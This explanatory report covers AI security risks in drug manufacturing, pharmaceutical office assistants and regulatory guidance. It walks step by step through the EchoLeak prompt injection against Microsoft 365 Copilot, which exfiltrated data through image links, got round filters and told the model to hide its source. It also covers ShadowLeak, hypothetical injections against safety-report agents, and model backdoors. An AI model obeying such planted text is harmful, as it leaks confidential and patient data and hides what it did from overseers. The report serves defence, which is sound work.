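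Attacks that use false sensor readings also work outside simulations, at least on a small scale. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) tested a three-stage attack on a physical temperature-control kit made for teaching. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the whole control system. Their defence added random noise to the controller, which prevented the attacker from completing the first stage and made the attack visible. A drug maker would have to show that the extra noise did not harm the product.

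### Fooling the fault detectors

Factories also use AI to recognise faults from patterns in many readings. An attacker can fool this AI by making small changes to the readings with the same gradient methods that fool image models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks and five defences on three neural networks and found all three networks highly vulnerable. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare fault detectors.

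*Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) reports how models that diagnose machine faults from vibrations performed under attack. On unaltered data, even the worst model was 99.43% accurate. The fast gradient sign method caused wrong answers 80% to 97.5% of the time on average, depending on the model, and projected gradient descent did so 95% to 99.95% of the time. Accuracy in normal use therefore did not predict how well the models would withstand attack.

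Here too, an attacker may not need to alter many readings. *针对工业故障分类系统的单变量攻击及其防御*, a Chinese study of attacks on fault classifiers, altered only one variable at a time in the Tennessee Eastman data and in data on steel plate faults. Adversarial training was an effective defence in its tests.

A plant's ordinary safety features can make attacks harder to detect. Control systems often ignore or smooth over brief odd readings so that one bad sensor does not stop production. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* tested this kind of masking on Tennessee Eastman data and found that it kept operations stable but made the detector miss significantly more attacks. Engineers could send the raw readings to the detector and the smoothed ones only to the controller.

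None of these experiments took place in a drug plant. The teaching kit is probably the closest match to a bioreactor because it was a real process under feedback control, but heating a small device is far simpler than growing cells. The results show that the methods work, but not how often they would succeed against a plant whose staff also take laboratory samples.

### What a plant outage costs

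The best-documented cyberattack on drug manufacturing, NotPetya, did not involve AI. On 27 June 2017, the malware spread through a doctored update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. It hit many companies, including the US drug maker Merck. According to a New Jersey appeals court ruling on Merck's insurance claim, the malware infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total.

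The attack temporarily stopped production. In its 2017 annual report, Merck reported about $260 million in lost sales and about $285 million in other costs after some insurance payments. Partly because of the shutdown, Merck also borrowed doses of its vaccine Gardasil 9 from a US government stockpile, which reduced sales by about another $240 million. In its insurance claim, the company put its total loss at $1.4 billion.

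Merck does not seem to have been the intended target. A plant can therefore lose its AI, along with its other systems, in an attack aimed at someone else. Operators who rely on a soft sensor also need to know how to run the process without it.

FulcrumSec, the group that broke into Novo Nordisk, says it holds data about the software and machinery in the company's factories and has chosen not to release it. Novo Nordisk has not confirmed this. If the claim is true, an attacker with the data might need to do less of the listening described in *No Need to Know Physics*, but would still need a way into the plant.

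No attack in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to have changed the readings or the AI models in a drug plant, but this is only weak evidence that none did. A company can hardly overlook an outage like Merck's, whereas it might attribute gradually falsified readings to a poor batch and never look for an attacker.

### The EU's draft rules

Medicines made for the European Union must meet its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which include annexes on particular subjects. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a new Annex 22 on AI and a revised Annex 11 on computer systems. EMA's inspectors had drafted both with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of medicines inspectorates.

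PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A soft sensor that controls the feed to a bioreactor would almost certainly count. The draft allows only models that are *static*, meaning they do not learn from new data during use, and *deterministic*, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It rules out generative AI and large language models in critical uses. In other uses, qualified staff must be responsible for checking the output.

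Test data must cover common and rare conditions, and experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests should confirm the correct answers. If the company splits one dataset into training and test data, the people who train the model must never have had access to the test portion. The company must log who opens or changes the test data and keep no copies elsewhere. These rules are meant to produce an unbiased estimate of performance, but they also make it harder for an insider to build a tampered model that passes, although a model with a backdoor still would. A company that wanted to test its model on simulated attacks would have to justify doing so, because the draft discourages artificial test data.

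A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's performance and keep records, and may have to check every output. No one could check every estimate from a soft sensor that produces one every few minutes, so such a model needs full testing.

The company must also monitor the model's performance in use and check whether its inputs still resemble those it was tested on. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example from Sachin Bhandari, a consultant who advised a company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved them all. A review of several months' ratings then showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, although some should have been. It had learned from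 a plant that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. Nobody had attacked the tool, but an attacker who slightly shifted many outputs would produce a similar pattern.

Annex 22 hardly mentions security. It calls for companies to detect unauthorised changes to a model, but it does not discuss evasion, poisoning or false sensor data. Most of the security rules are in PIC/S's *Annex 11*, which calls for separate networks with strict firewalls, multifactor authentication for remote access to critical systems, prompt installation of security updates, and regular penetration tests of critical internet-facing systems. *Annex 11 Draft*, an early analysis on a GMP training site, welcomes the revision but predicts that these tests will raise costs considerably.

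Neither annex was final in the latest official accounts. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to Bhandari, who still described it as a draft on 4 November 2026. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that Annex 11 drew about 2,900 comments, which EMA's drafting group had sorted but not yet reviewed in detail in April. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending both texts to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, gave early 2027 as the expected publication date for Annex 22. The 2011 version of Annex 11 remains in force until the new one replaces it.

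The ban on generative AI is the part most likely to change. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of excluding a whole technology. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to consider this. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, including how to validate models that adapt and whether some decisions are too critical to leave to AI under any combination of safeguards. EMA also asked whether Annex 22 should cover tampering or Annex 11 was enough.

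*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that lifting the ban may make little difference, because language models would struggle to meet the other requirements. For example, a company that rents a language model usually cannot find out what data the model was trained on, so it cannot prove that the test data are new to the model.

### Fixed models and slow fixes

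Allowing only static, deterministic models has security benefits. An attacker cannot gradually retrain a static model by feeding it false readings, and the company can check a deterministic model for tampering by rerunning stored inputs, as with the reference images for AIM-NASH. Without a language model, the control loop is also not exposed to prompt injection.

None of this would have stopped the attack on the glucose reading, which left the model untouched. A static model also keeps any weakness it has until someone replaces it, and validation makes replacement slow. The draft of Annex 11 requires companies to validate a system again after any significant change that may affect quality, safety or data. It also says companies should install critical security updates promptly, in some cases immediately. An update that a company has to install immediately may therefore require weeks of testing.

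Under the draft, only significant changes need new validation, and a company can skip retesting a model if it justifies the decision. Systems that miss critical updates should be cut off from other networks where relevant. Isolation works well for a computer that can run on its own, but a soft sensor has to receive measurements and send estimates to the controller.

Operating system updates are easier to handle because the company can prepare tests in advance and run them on a spare copy of the system as soon as an update arrives. If the weakness is in the model itself, someone has to retrain it and repeat the acceptance tests. The safest immediate response may then be to switch the model off and go back to testing samples in the laboratory.

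### Defences around the bioreactor

*Network separation* makes it harder for an attacker to reach the reading. A plant can send data to the office through a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data out but nothing in. Such a gateway would have been a serious obstacle to malware like NotPetya. It does not suit a soft sensor that runs in a vendor's cloud, because the estimate has to come back into the plant. A static model can instead run on a computer inside the plant's network. Engineers' laptops and USB drives can still carry malware past the gateway, and Annex 11 would restrict USB drives for that reason.

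*Independent sensors* are the best defence against the slow attack, provided that their results travel by a separate route. Suppose the soft sensor's typical error is 0.3 g/L and the laboratory's is 0.1. The typical gap between them is then

√(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 g/L

If the plant sets an alarm at three times that, or 0.95 g/L, to avoid constant false alarms, a single sample would reveal a false 0.5 g/L only about 8% of the time. If errors on different days are unrelated, the average of nine daily samples is three times as precise, so the alarm limit can drop to 0.32 g/L and the chance of catching the attack rises to about 96%. Nine days is a long time in a culture that may last two weeks, so a valuable product may justify several samples a day.

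Some plants use the laboratory result to correct the soft sensor. This would cancel much of the false 0.5 g/L, but it could hide the attack unless someone records the size of each correction. An attacker who could change the laboratory results would gain another way to steer the process. If the correction is automatic, inspectors might decide that the model is no longer static under Annex 22.

*Physical plausibility checks* compare a reading with what the equipment could have done. If the pump can add at most 1 g/L of glucose an hour, the software should reject a reading that shows a rise of 0.5 g/L in five minutes. These checks catch the sudden version of the attack but miss the slow one, in which the readings hardly change and the missing glucose is less than 1% of the total.

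A better check is for the computer that runs the soft sensor to keep its own log of estimates, and for a separate program to compare them with the values the controller received. If the attacker added 0.5 g/L in transit, the two sets of values would differ at once. This check would not detect changes made to the light readings before the model used them, so the plant would still need the laboratory samples.

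*Safe fallback* means deciding in advance what happens when a check fails. The controller could hold the feed at a rate that worked in earlier batches while staff take a sample. Stopping the pump would be worse, since cells that consume 0.25 g/L an hour would use up 1.5 g/L in six hours. Annex 22 suggests that a model might mark an outcome as "undecided" when its confidence is low, which could also trigger the fallback. This signal is not enough on its own, because a model can report high confidence for an input that an attacker has altered.

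*Change control* covers the model and the settings around it. An insider could enter the false 0.5 g/L as a calibration adjustment, or widen an alarm limit so that the gap triggers no alarm. Annex 11 would restrict who can change alarm limits and require an *audit trail*, a record of who changed what, when and why. Someone not directly involved should normally review this record before the batch is released. This audit trail records only what people do through the system, so malware that alters readings on their way to the controller would leave no entry. The reviewer therefore also needs the comparison of the two logs.

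## Office assistants and AI agents with access to company data

The EU's draft manufacturing rules would keep language models out of critical decisions in the factory, but in the office, drug companies' software suppliers are giving these models access to confidential files, trial documents and safety reports. An assistant can leak the material it reads, and in 2025 researchers showed that a stranger could cause such a leak by sending a single e-mail.

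### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker e-mailed an employee. The message read like an ordinary business request but contained instructions for Copilot, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed them.
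2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files, and retrieved the attacker's e-mail along with internal documents.
3. Following the planted text, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A second filter removed links to outside sites, but it overlooked links written in a less common format.
4. The employee's program tried to load the image, which meant sending out the address with the confidential details in it. A third safeguard allowed images only from approved sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch pages from elsewhere.

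The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The e-mail also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. An earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and described in *Trust No AI* (2024), worked similarly but required the user to click a link.

Copilot opened only files that the employee was allowed to open, so the file permissions worked. The fault was that text from outside the company could influence what Copilot did with those files. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim's researchers argued that an outside e-mail should never be able to do this.

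Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack targeted a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

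A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. An e-mail contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a company's own monitoring could miss this request because it came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer. This attack was also a demonstration, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

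### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that a system is in danger when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. An attacker can use that text to instruct the model to find private data and send it out. A leak needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them stops it.

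| What the company removes | What the EchoLeak e-mail could still do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Make Copilot send out something harmless | Answers based on company files |
| Untrusted text | Nothing, because the model never reads it | Summaries of mail from outside |
| The way out | Put confidential details in an answer that only the employee sees | Images from the web, browsing and automatic sending |

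Each of these has a drawback, so suppliers tend to filter instead of removing anything. However, *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

The rule needs adjusting for agents that can act. An agent that can delete a record or change a dose in a document can do harm without seeing any private data, if it reads an attacker's text and has permission to make the change. Cutting off the agent's access to private data therefore prevents leaks but does not prevent sabotage.

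### The Binance theft, a case from another industry

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by misusing one of Binance's own AI tools. Unlike EchoLeak, this is a confirmed incident, but it did not involve a drug company. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's report.

In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a doctored developer tool. The exchange noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and several colleagues did. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job interview, and the engineer downloaded a "coding assignment" containing malware onto a work computer.

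On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it took over the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. On the first engineer's computer, they found a token that let them install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used the token to run a script that emptied several wallets.

Press accounts of the report do not identify the AI tool or explain how it gave access to the other two computers. Prompt injection may have played no part, because someone who controls an employee's computer can give the tool instructions directly. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

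Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, has since said that the company loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). She said this may have contributed to the theft, but the final technical cause was still unknown in late November, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in an attack that otherwise used classic techniques. That seems right, and it makes the case more relevant to drug companies, which are also connecting AI tools to systems that used to be separate. Drug companies would also find recovery harder. About $2.85 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency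 had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and copied trial results can't be recovered that way.

### What drug companies could buy by late 2026

General office assistants came first. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had added Copilot to their Microsoft software by mid-2024. Products designed for drug companies followed, many of them from Veeva. More than 1,500 life sciences customers use Veeva's software to manage trials, documents and safety reports. Veeva says its agents have direct access to the data, documents and workflows in its applications.

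Veeva was selling agents for safety and quality work in May 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Simplification, standardisation & AI-enabled industry* (2026). It also presented a tool that drafts regulatory submission documents inside Microsoft Word. On 1 September, Veeva (2026) announced Falcon Safety, which takes in reports of *adverse events* (harmful events in people taking a medicine), processes them and handles follow-up. It can also feed reports into rival safety databases. Three weeks later, Veeva announced Falcon Router, an agent that finds possible adverse events and sends them to the right place. Oracle also advertises AI for taking in and managing cases in its Argus safety software.

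There is less evidence that drug companies use these products. The Swedish company Sobi told the May conference that it had Veeva's AI "up and running" but did not specify the task. Veeva did not plan to open its Falcon agents to early adopters until November 2026, so few companies can have relied on them for long. The attacks in the next two sections are hypothetical.

| | Assistant that drafts regulatory documents | Agent that takes in adverse event reports |
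|---|---|---|
| Private data it reads | Unpublished trial results, manufacturing details, letters from regulators | Names and health details of patients, earlier reports |
| Untrusted text it reads | Contractors' reports, published papers, e-mail from outside | Every incoming report |
| What it can do | Search files, write and revise drafts, perhaps search the web | Create cases, grade their seriousness, mark duplicates, send follow-up questions |
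| What an attacker could gain | Early knowledge of a trial's result, or a misleading draft | Patients' details, or real reports that nobody acts on |

### An assistant that drafts regulatory documents

Suppose a medical writer asks an assistant to summarise a trial's safety results, which the company has not yet announced. The assistant searches the project folder and finds the results, along with a contractor's report that contains hidden text. As in EchoLeak, the text tells the assistant to put the main result into the web address of an image. Whoever receives the result could trade the company's shares before the announcement.

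The company can prevent this fairly easily because a writer rarely needs the web and confidential results in the same task. One assistant could search published papers but have no access to company files. Another could read the files but have no outside connection and display no images or links. The writer would have to check any text before copying it between them, since anything from the first assistant is still untrusted.

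This separation does not protect the draft itself. Planted text could make the assistant leave a side effect out of the summary, as it made a model omit illnesses in the experiment by Hauke and colleagues. Omissions are hard to spot by reading the summary alone, so a writer should compare the draft with the trial's own tables of side effects. Ordinary software can check that every serious event in the tables appears in the draft.

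### An agent that takes in adverse event reports

An intake agent is harder to protect because it has to read messages from strangers. According to TCS, an IT services company, drug-safety teams handle case reports, call-centre records, social media notes and health records. A company cannot refuse reports from people it does not know, since any of them may be the first to describe a dangerous side effect.

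The attacker can also get data out through the agent's replies. If a report is incomplete, the agent may write back to the sender, who in this case is the attacker. The attacker could plant an instruction for the agent to include details of similar cases in its reply. The attacker wouldn't need a hidden image, and to an outbound filter the reply would look like an ordinary follow-up to the address on the report.

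Anyone can already send in a false report, so prompt injection adds little as long as the agent can affect only the report it is reading. It becomes much more useful to an attacker if the agent can also affect other cases. For example, an attacker could put an instruction in a report that makes the agent mark 30 real reports of liver damage as duplicates of one another, so that the safety team counts one case instead of 30.

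The main defence is therefore to give the agent access to one case at a time. It could extract the drug, reaction and date into fixed fields, and ordinary software could then search for duplicates and list possible matches for a person to confirm. Follow-up messages could contain only approved questions. The agent would still read untrusted text, but it could not reveal another patient's data or close their case.

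Safety databases usually keep a written account of each case, and instructions planted by an attacker can still survive in it. If a second agent reads hundreds of these accounts to look for patterns, it will read those instructions too. The company has to treat the accounts as untrusted for as long as it keeps them.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Data can leak without an attacker when employees paste it into an AI tool the company has not approved. For example, a writer might paste an unpublished trial report into a personal chatbot account and ask for a shorter version. The company has no record of that copy and cannot control how long the provider keeps it. Anyone who breaks into the account may also be able to read it.

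Connecting an unapproved assistant to a work mailbox is worse than pasting in one document. The assistant can then read both confidential mail and mail from strangers, and it may also be able to browse the web. ShadowLeak exploited this combination, and the security team would not know that the assistant had such access.

It is hard to say how often staff do either of these things. Surveys depend on people admitting they broke a rule, and many published figures come from companies that sell software to block the practice. A sponsor can get a better estimate from its own network records, which show how many staff visit AI services and how much data they upload, but miss anything done on a personal phone.

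Blocking the best-known services stops some of this, but staff with a real need will look for another tool. An approved assistant that does the job well gives them much less reason to look. Segal's point about fake job interviews also applies here. An employee who has broken a rule has a reason to keep quiet, so a company that wants to hear about mistakes early should promise in advance not to punish people for reporting them. Binance seems to have been stricter. InternetUA reports that seven employees failed a simulated attack after the theft and that Binance warned them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. The warning may make staff more careful, but also slower to report a real mistake.

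### Permissions and separate identities

Many assistants use the login of the person they are working for. This is convenient, but the assistant can then open years of files unrelated to the task, and the company's records may not show whether the person or the assistant opened them.

An agent with its own identity can have its own, narrower permissions. For each request, the system should allow only what both the user and the agent may do:

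allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Suppose a writer can open 20,000 documents, including all 300 in one submission, and the drafting agent can open only those 300. A successful prompt injection would then expose at most 300 documents, or 1.5% of what the writer's own login would expose. Checking the user's own permissions is just as important, because otherwise a junior employee, or an intruder at that employee's computer, could ask an agent with broader access to open files or machines that the employee could not reach directly.

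Separate identities also let administrators switch off one agent without locking out its users. They do not help if administrators widen the agent's permissions whenever it fails at a task. Binance responded to the theft in part by rebuilding the AI tool's access controls. EconoTimes reports that the company will also limit staff to the information their jobs require and has invited three outside firms to audit its security.

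### Approvals, filters and logs

Asking a person to approve each consequential action works when the action is visible and rare. Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which data leaked when a program loaded an image, without a request from Copilot to send anything. Approval also becomes a formality at high volumes. Reviewing 1,000 adverse event reports at one minute each would take a person nearly 17 hours. The company could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as closing a serious case or sending free text outside the company. The request should reach the reviewer on a different device, because the thieves at Binance controlled employees' computers and could have clicked "approve" themselves.

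Filters have a poor record against a determined attacker. EchoLeak got past three safeguards, each of which would have stopped a cruder version of the attack. This is a single case and gives no rate of failure, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is discouraging. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious e-mails and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is

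1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who can buy the same assistant may succeed more often by testing messages on it first and sending only one that works. Cleaning retrieved documents was also unreliable in tests by Lee, Jang and Choi, and it made one medical model worse.

Binance's figures also show that the number of blocked attacks is a poor measure of security. Muncaster reports that the company had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only one it missed, Binance stopped 98% of the attacks (57 of 58) and still lost $6.3 billion.

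A list of approved destinations is a stronger defense than a filter that looks for suspicious text, provided that nothing on the list forwards requests elsewhere, as the Teams service did. The list can be empty for a drafting assistant.

Logs let the company find out what an attacker obtained, though they don't prevent a leak. For every answer, the software around the model should record the user's request, each document the model read, and each outside address the system contacted. The model should not write this record itself, since the EchoLeak e-mail told Copilot not to mention its source. If the assistant runs on a supplier's servers, the contract should give the sponsor access to the supplier's records as well. These logs will contain confidential text, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the files they describe.

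## What drug regulators ask of AI used as evidence

Drug regulators pay the closest attention to AI when its output becomes evidence about a medicine, such as a biopsy score or a prediction of who will have a side effect. They mostly want proof that the model is accurate on ordinary data, and they say far less about attackers. The EU AI Act names poisoning and evasion attacks, but it probably does not cover most models used in drug trials.

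### The FDA's draft guidance

The main American document is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The agency issued it as a draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have finalised it, so sponsors still have to work from the draft. A May 2026 copy of FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still calls it a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as pending. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the drug centre's February list of drafts planned for the year, does not include a revised draft, but the list does not cover final versions.

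More has changed around the document than in it. By July, the drug centre was planning a supplement on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The same month, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work. In November, the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. (It now writes "super intelligence" instead of AI, under an executive order.)

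The draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to the models that FulcrumSec says it took from Novo Nordisk or to those the MELLODDY partners trained. It also excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, such as by drafting a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. That condition makes some cases uncertain, such as an assistant that drops a side effect from a safety summary, and the FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early. The draft does cover AI that processes reports of side effects from drugs on the market, but companies generally keep the paperwork for this AI themselves and show it to inspectors on request.

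In its guidance, the FDA wants to establish a model's *credibility*, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular context of use. It mentions cybersecurity in only one footnote, where it places the topic outside the guidance's scope and tells sponsors to consider it when they deploy a model.

### How the FDA rates a model's risk

The FDA combines two ratings into a *model risk*. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence on the same question. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be, based on the severity and probability of the harm. The sponsor rates each separately, and the risk rises with either. A higher risk means stricter tests and more documentation.

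The draft works through two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The decision would be based only on the model's output, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. Together, these two ratings make the model risk high.

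Drug B is an injection sold in vials. A camera system with an AI model checks how full each vial is. A wrong fill could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence of an error is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch before release, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium.

The Drug B rating makes sense for ordinary errors, but an attacker may be able to get around the second check. Suppose a fault underfills 1% of the vials in a large batch, and someone has tampered with the model so that it passes them. If staff measure 20 vials chosen at random, the chance that they find even one underfilled vial is

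1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Testing the sample at least measures the liquid itself, which the attacker cannot change by altering an image. For Drug A, a sponsor might try to lower the model's influence by having a doctor confirm each decision. But if the doctor reads the same falsified blood result as the model, the doctor's check lowers the risk rating without reducing the danger from an attack.

### The seven steps applied to Drug A

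The FDA's Drug A example stops at step 3 because the later steps depend on the details of the trial. The table continues the example through the remaining steps. Its third column lists anything in the draft that bears on security, even if the FDA included it for another reason.

| Step | What the FDA asks for | What bears on security | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | "Which participants are at low risk and can go home?" | Nothing | Work out which error would do the most harm |
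| 2. Define the context of use | A statement that the model alone decides, using baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Nothing directly, but the inputs listed are the ones to protect | Falsify one of those inputs |
| 3. Assess the risk | Ratings for influence and consequence, both high here | The footnote that excludes cybersecurity | Cause on purpose an error that is rare by chance |
| 4. Plan the tests | Details of the model, its data, its training and its evaluation | How staff store and control the data, and where any pre-trained model came from | Plant a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test data |
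| 5. Carry out the plan | The tests themselves, ideally after discussion with the FDA | Nothing | Alter the test data, or submit a clean copy of the model for testing |
| 6. Report the results | Results and any departures from the plan | Nothing | Replace the model after the report |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Acceptance, or more evidence, stricter tests, added controls, a different method or rejection | Controls to reduce risk, which could include security measures | Attack the accepted model through its inputs |

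Step 4 is the most demanding. The sponsor describes the model's architecture, inputs and settings, how people labelled the data, and whether training was federated. The sponsor also explains how it kept the test data separate, for instance by taking them from a different trial. If people will work with the model, the test should measure how well they perform together.

Some of what the FDA asks for would also help against an attack, though the FDA wants it for other reasons. If one site had invented patients in the training data, testing the model on another trial might show that it predicts badly there. Asking how the sponsor obtained a pre-trained model might reveal that it was downloaded from an abandoned account. But the finished plan describes the model in enough detail to help someone build an imitation and practise attacks on it, so the sponsor should protect the plan as carefully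 as the weights.

Including a cryptographic hash of the tested model in the report would easily close a gap in steps 5 and 6, because the sponsor could then show that the model in use is the same one. Reports can also carry attacks. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that the FDA introduced to help its staff write and summarise reports. Hidden text in a vendor's contribution to a credibility report could reach Elsa the same way a planted sentence reaches a screening system, though no such attempt has become public.

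The FDA also expects sponsors to keep checking some models after step 7, particularly in manufacturing, where a model may run for years.

### What a good test result says about an attack

As an invented example, suppose the sponsor tests Drug A's model on 2,000 participants from an earlier trial, 100 of whom had the reaction. The model rates 96 of those 100 as high risk, a sensitivity of 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. It rates 1,144 participants as low risk, four of whom (1 in 286) had the reaction. The FDA asks for performance figures with confidence intervals, and a sponsor might well be happy with these.

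Suppose the model calculates a score *s*, converts it into a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and sends home anyone whose risk is below 2%. One participant has a predicted risk of 10% (a score of −2.20), partly because a liver enzyme measured 120 units per litre. Each halving of the enzyme value lowers the score by 0.9. If someone changes the 120 to 30, which is two halvings, the score falls to −4.00 and the predicted risk to 1.8%, so the participant goes home.

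Nothing about the test result was wrong. It measured

sensitivity = P(the model flags the record *x*, given that the participant has the reaction)

whereas an attacker is interested in

sensitivity under attack = P(the model flags every version of *x* that the attacker can produce, given the same)

A model's accuracy under normal conditions is the best a sponsor can hope for under attack, since an attacker can always leave the record alone. It guarantees no minimum, and accuracy under attack can fall as low as zero. The experiments on machine-fault models showed how large the gap can be, since all of those models were more than 99% accurate until someone altered the readings.

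A backdoor is even harder to find this way. If its trigger is a combination of values that occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary records, a test on 2,000 records has a 98% chance of containing no examples of it. Even if one record did contain the trigger, the extra error would barely change the test result.

Ordinary test results are still useful because they give the sponsor a baseline for spotting departures. In a trial of 600 people, about 343 would go home, and on average 1.2 of them would have the reaction. If an attacker got two more such people sent home, the total might be three. Three or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the monitoring figures would hardly look alarming. But investigators would examine every life-threatening reaction individually, and they would find the changed enzyme value if they compared the model's input with the laboratory's own record.

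The attacker could also be a participant who wants to sleep at home, or a site that is short of beds.

### The joint principles and the rules for trials

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten short principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). The principles use much of the same vocabulary as the FDA's draft, including "context of use" and "model risk". Bleifer (2026) notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they are not formal guidance but indicate what future guidance may contain.

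The ten principles mention cybersecurity once, in the third, among the standards that AI should meet. The sixth calls for traceable and verifiable records of the data's origin and processing, which would help an investigator after suspected data poisoning. The seventh mentions robustness without defining it, and engineers often use that word to mean coping with noise, missing values or a different scanner rather than withstanding an attacker. A sponsor could reasonably claim to follow all ten principles without testing its model against an attack.

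The rules for running trials have more on security and less on AI. ICH E6(R3) is the current good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry. Its chapter on data governance covers trial data from capture to destruction. Under it, sponsors and investigators should keep audit trails switched on, protect the blinding, control who can use each system, and validate systems according to their effect on participants and results. The guideline also lists security measures to consider, such as firewalls, prompt patching, monitoring and penetration testing.

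These measures would make the attack on Drug A's model harder. The audit trail should record a change to the enzyme value in the trial database, but it might not record a change made between the database and the model unless the sponsor includes that connection in the system it validates. ICH E6(R3) has no separate tests for machine learning, so a penetration tester could examine the servers thoroughly without testing how the model handles manipulated inputs.

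A sponsor cannot pass its responsibility to a vendor by contract, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Safeguarding Clinical Trial Data in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm also warns that when nurses visit trial participants at home, laptops containing trial data can get lost or stolen on the way.

### The EU AI Act

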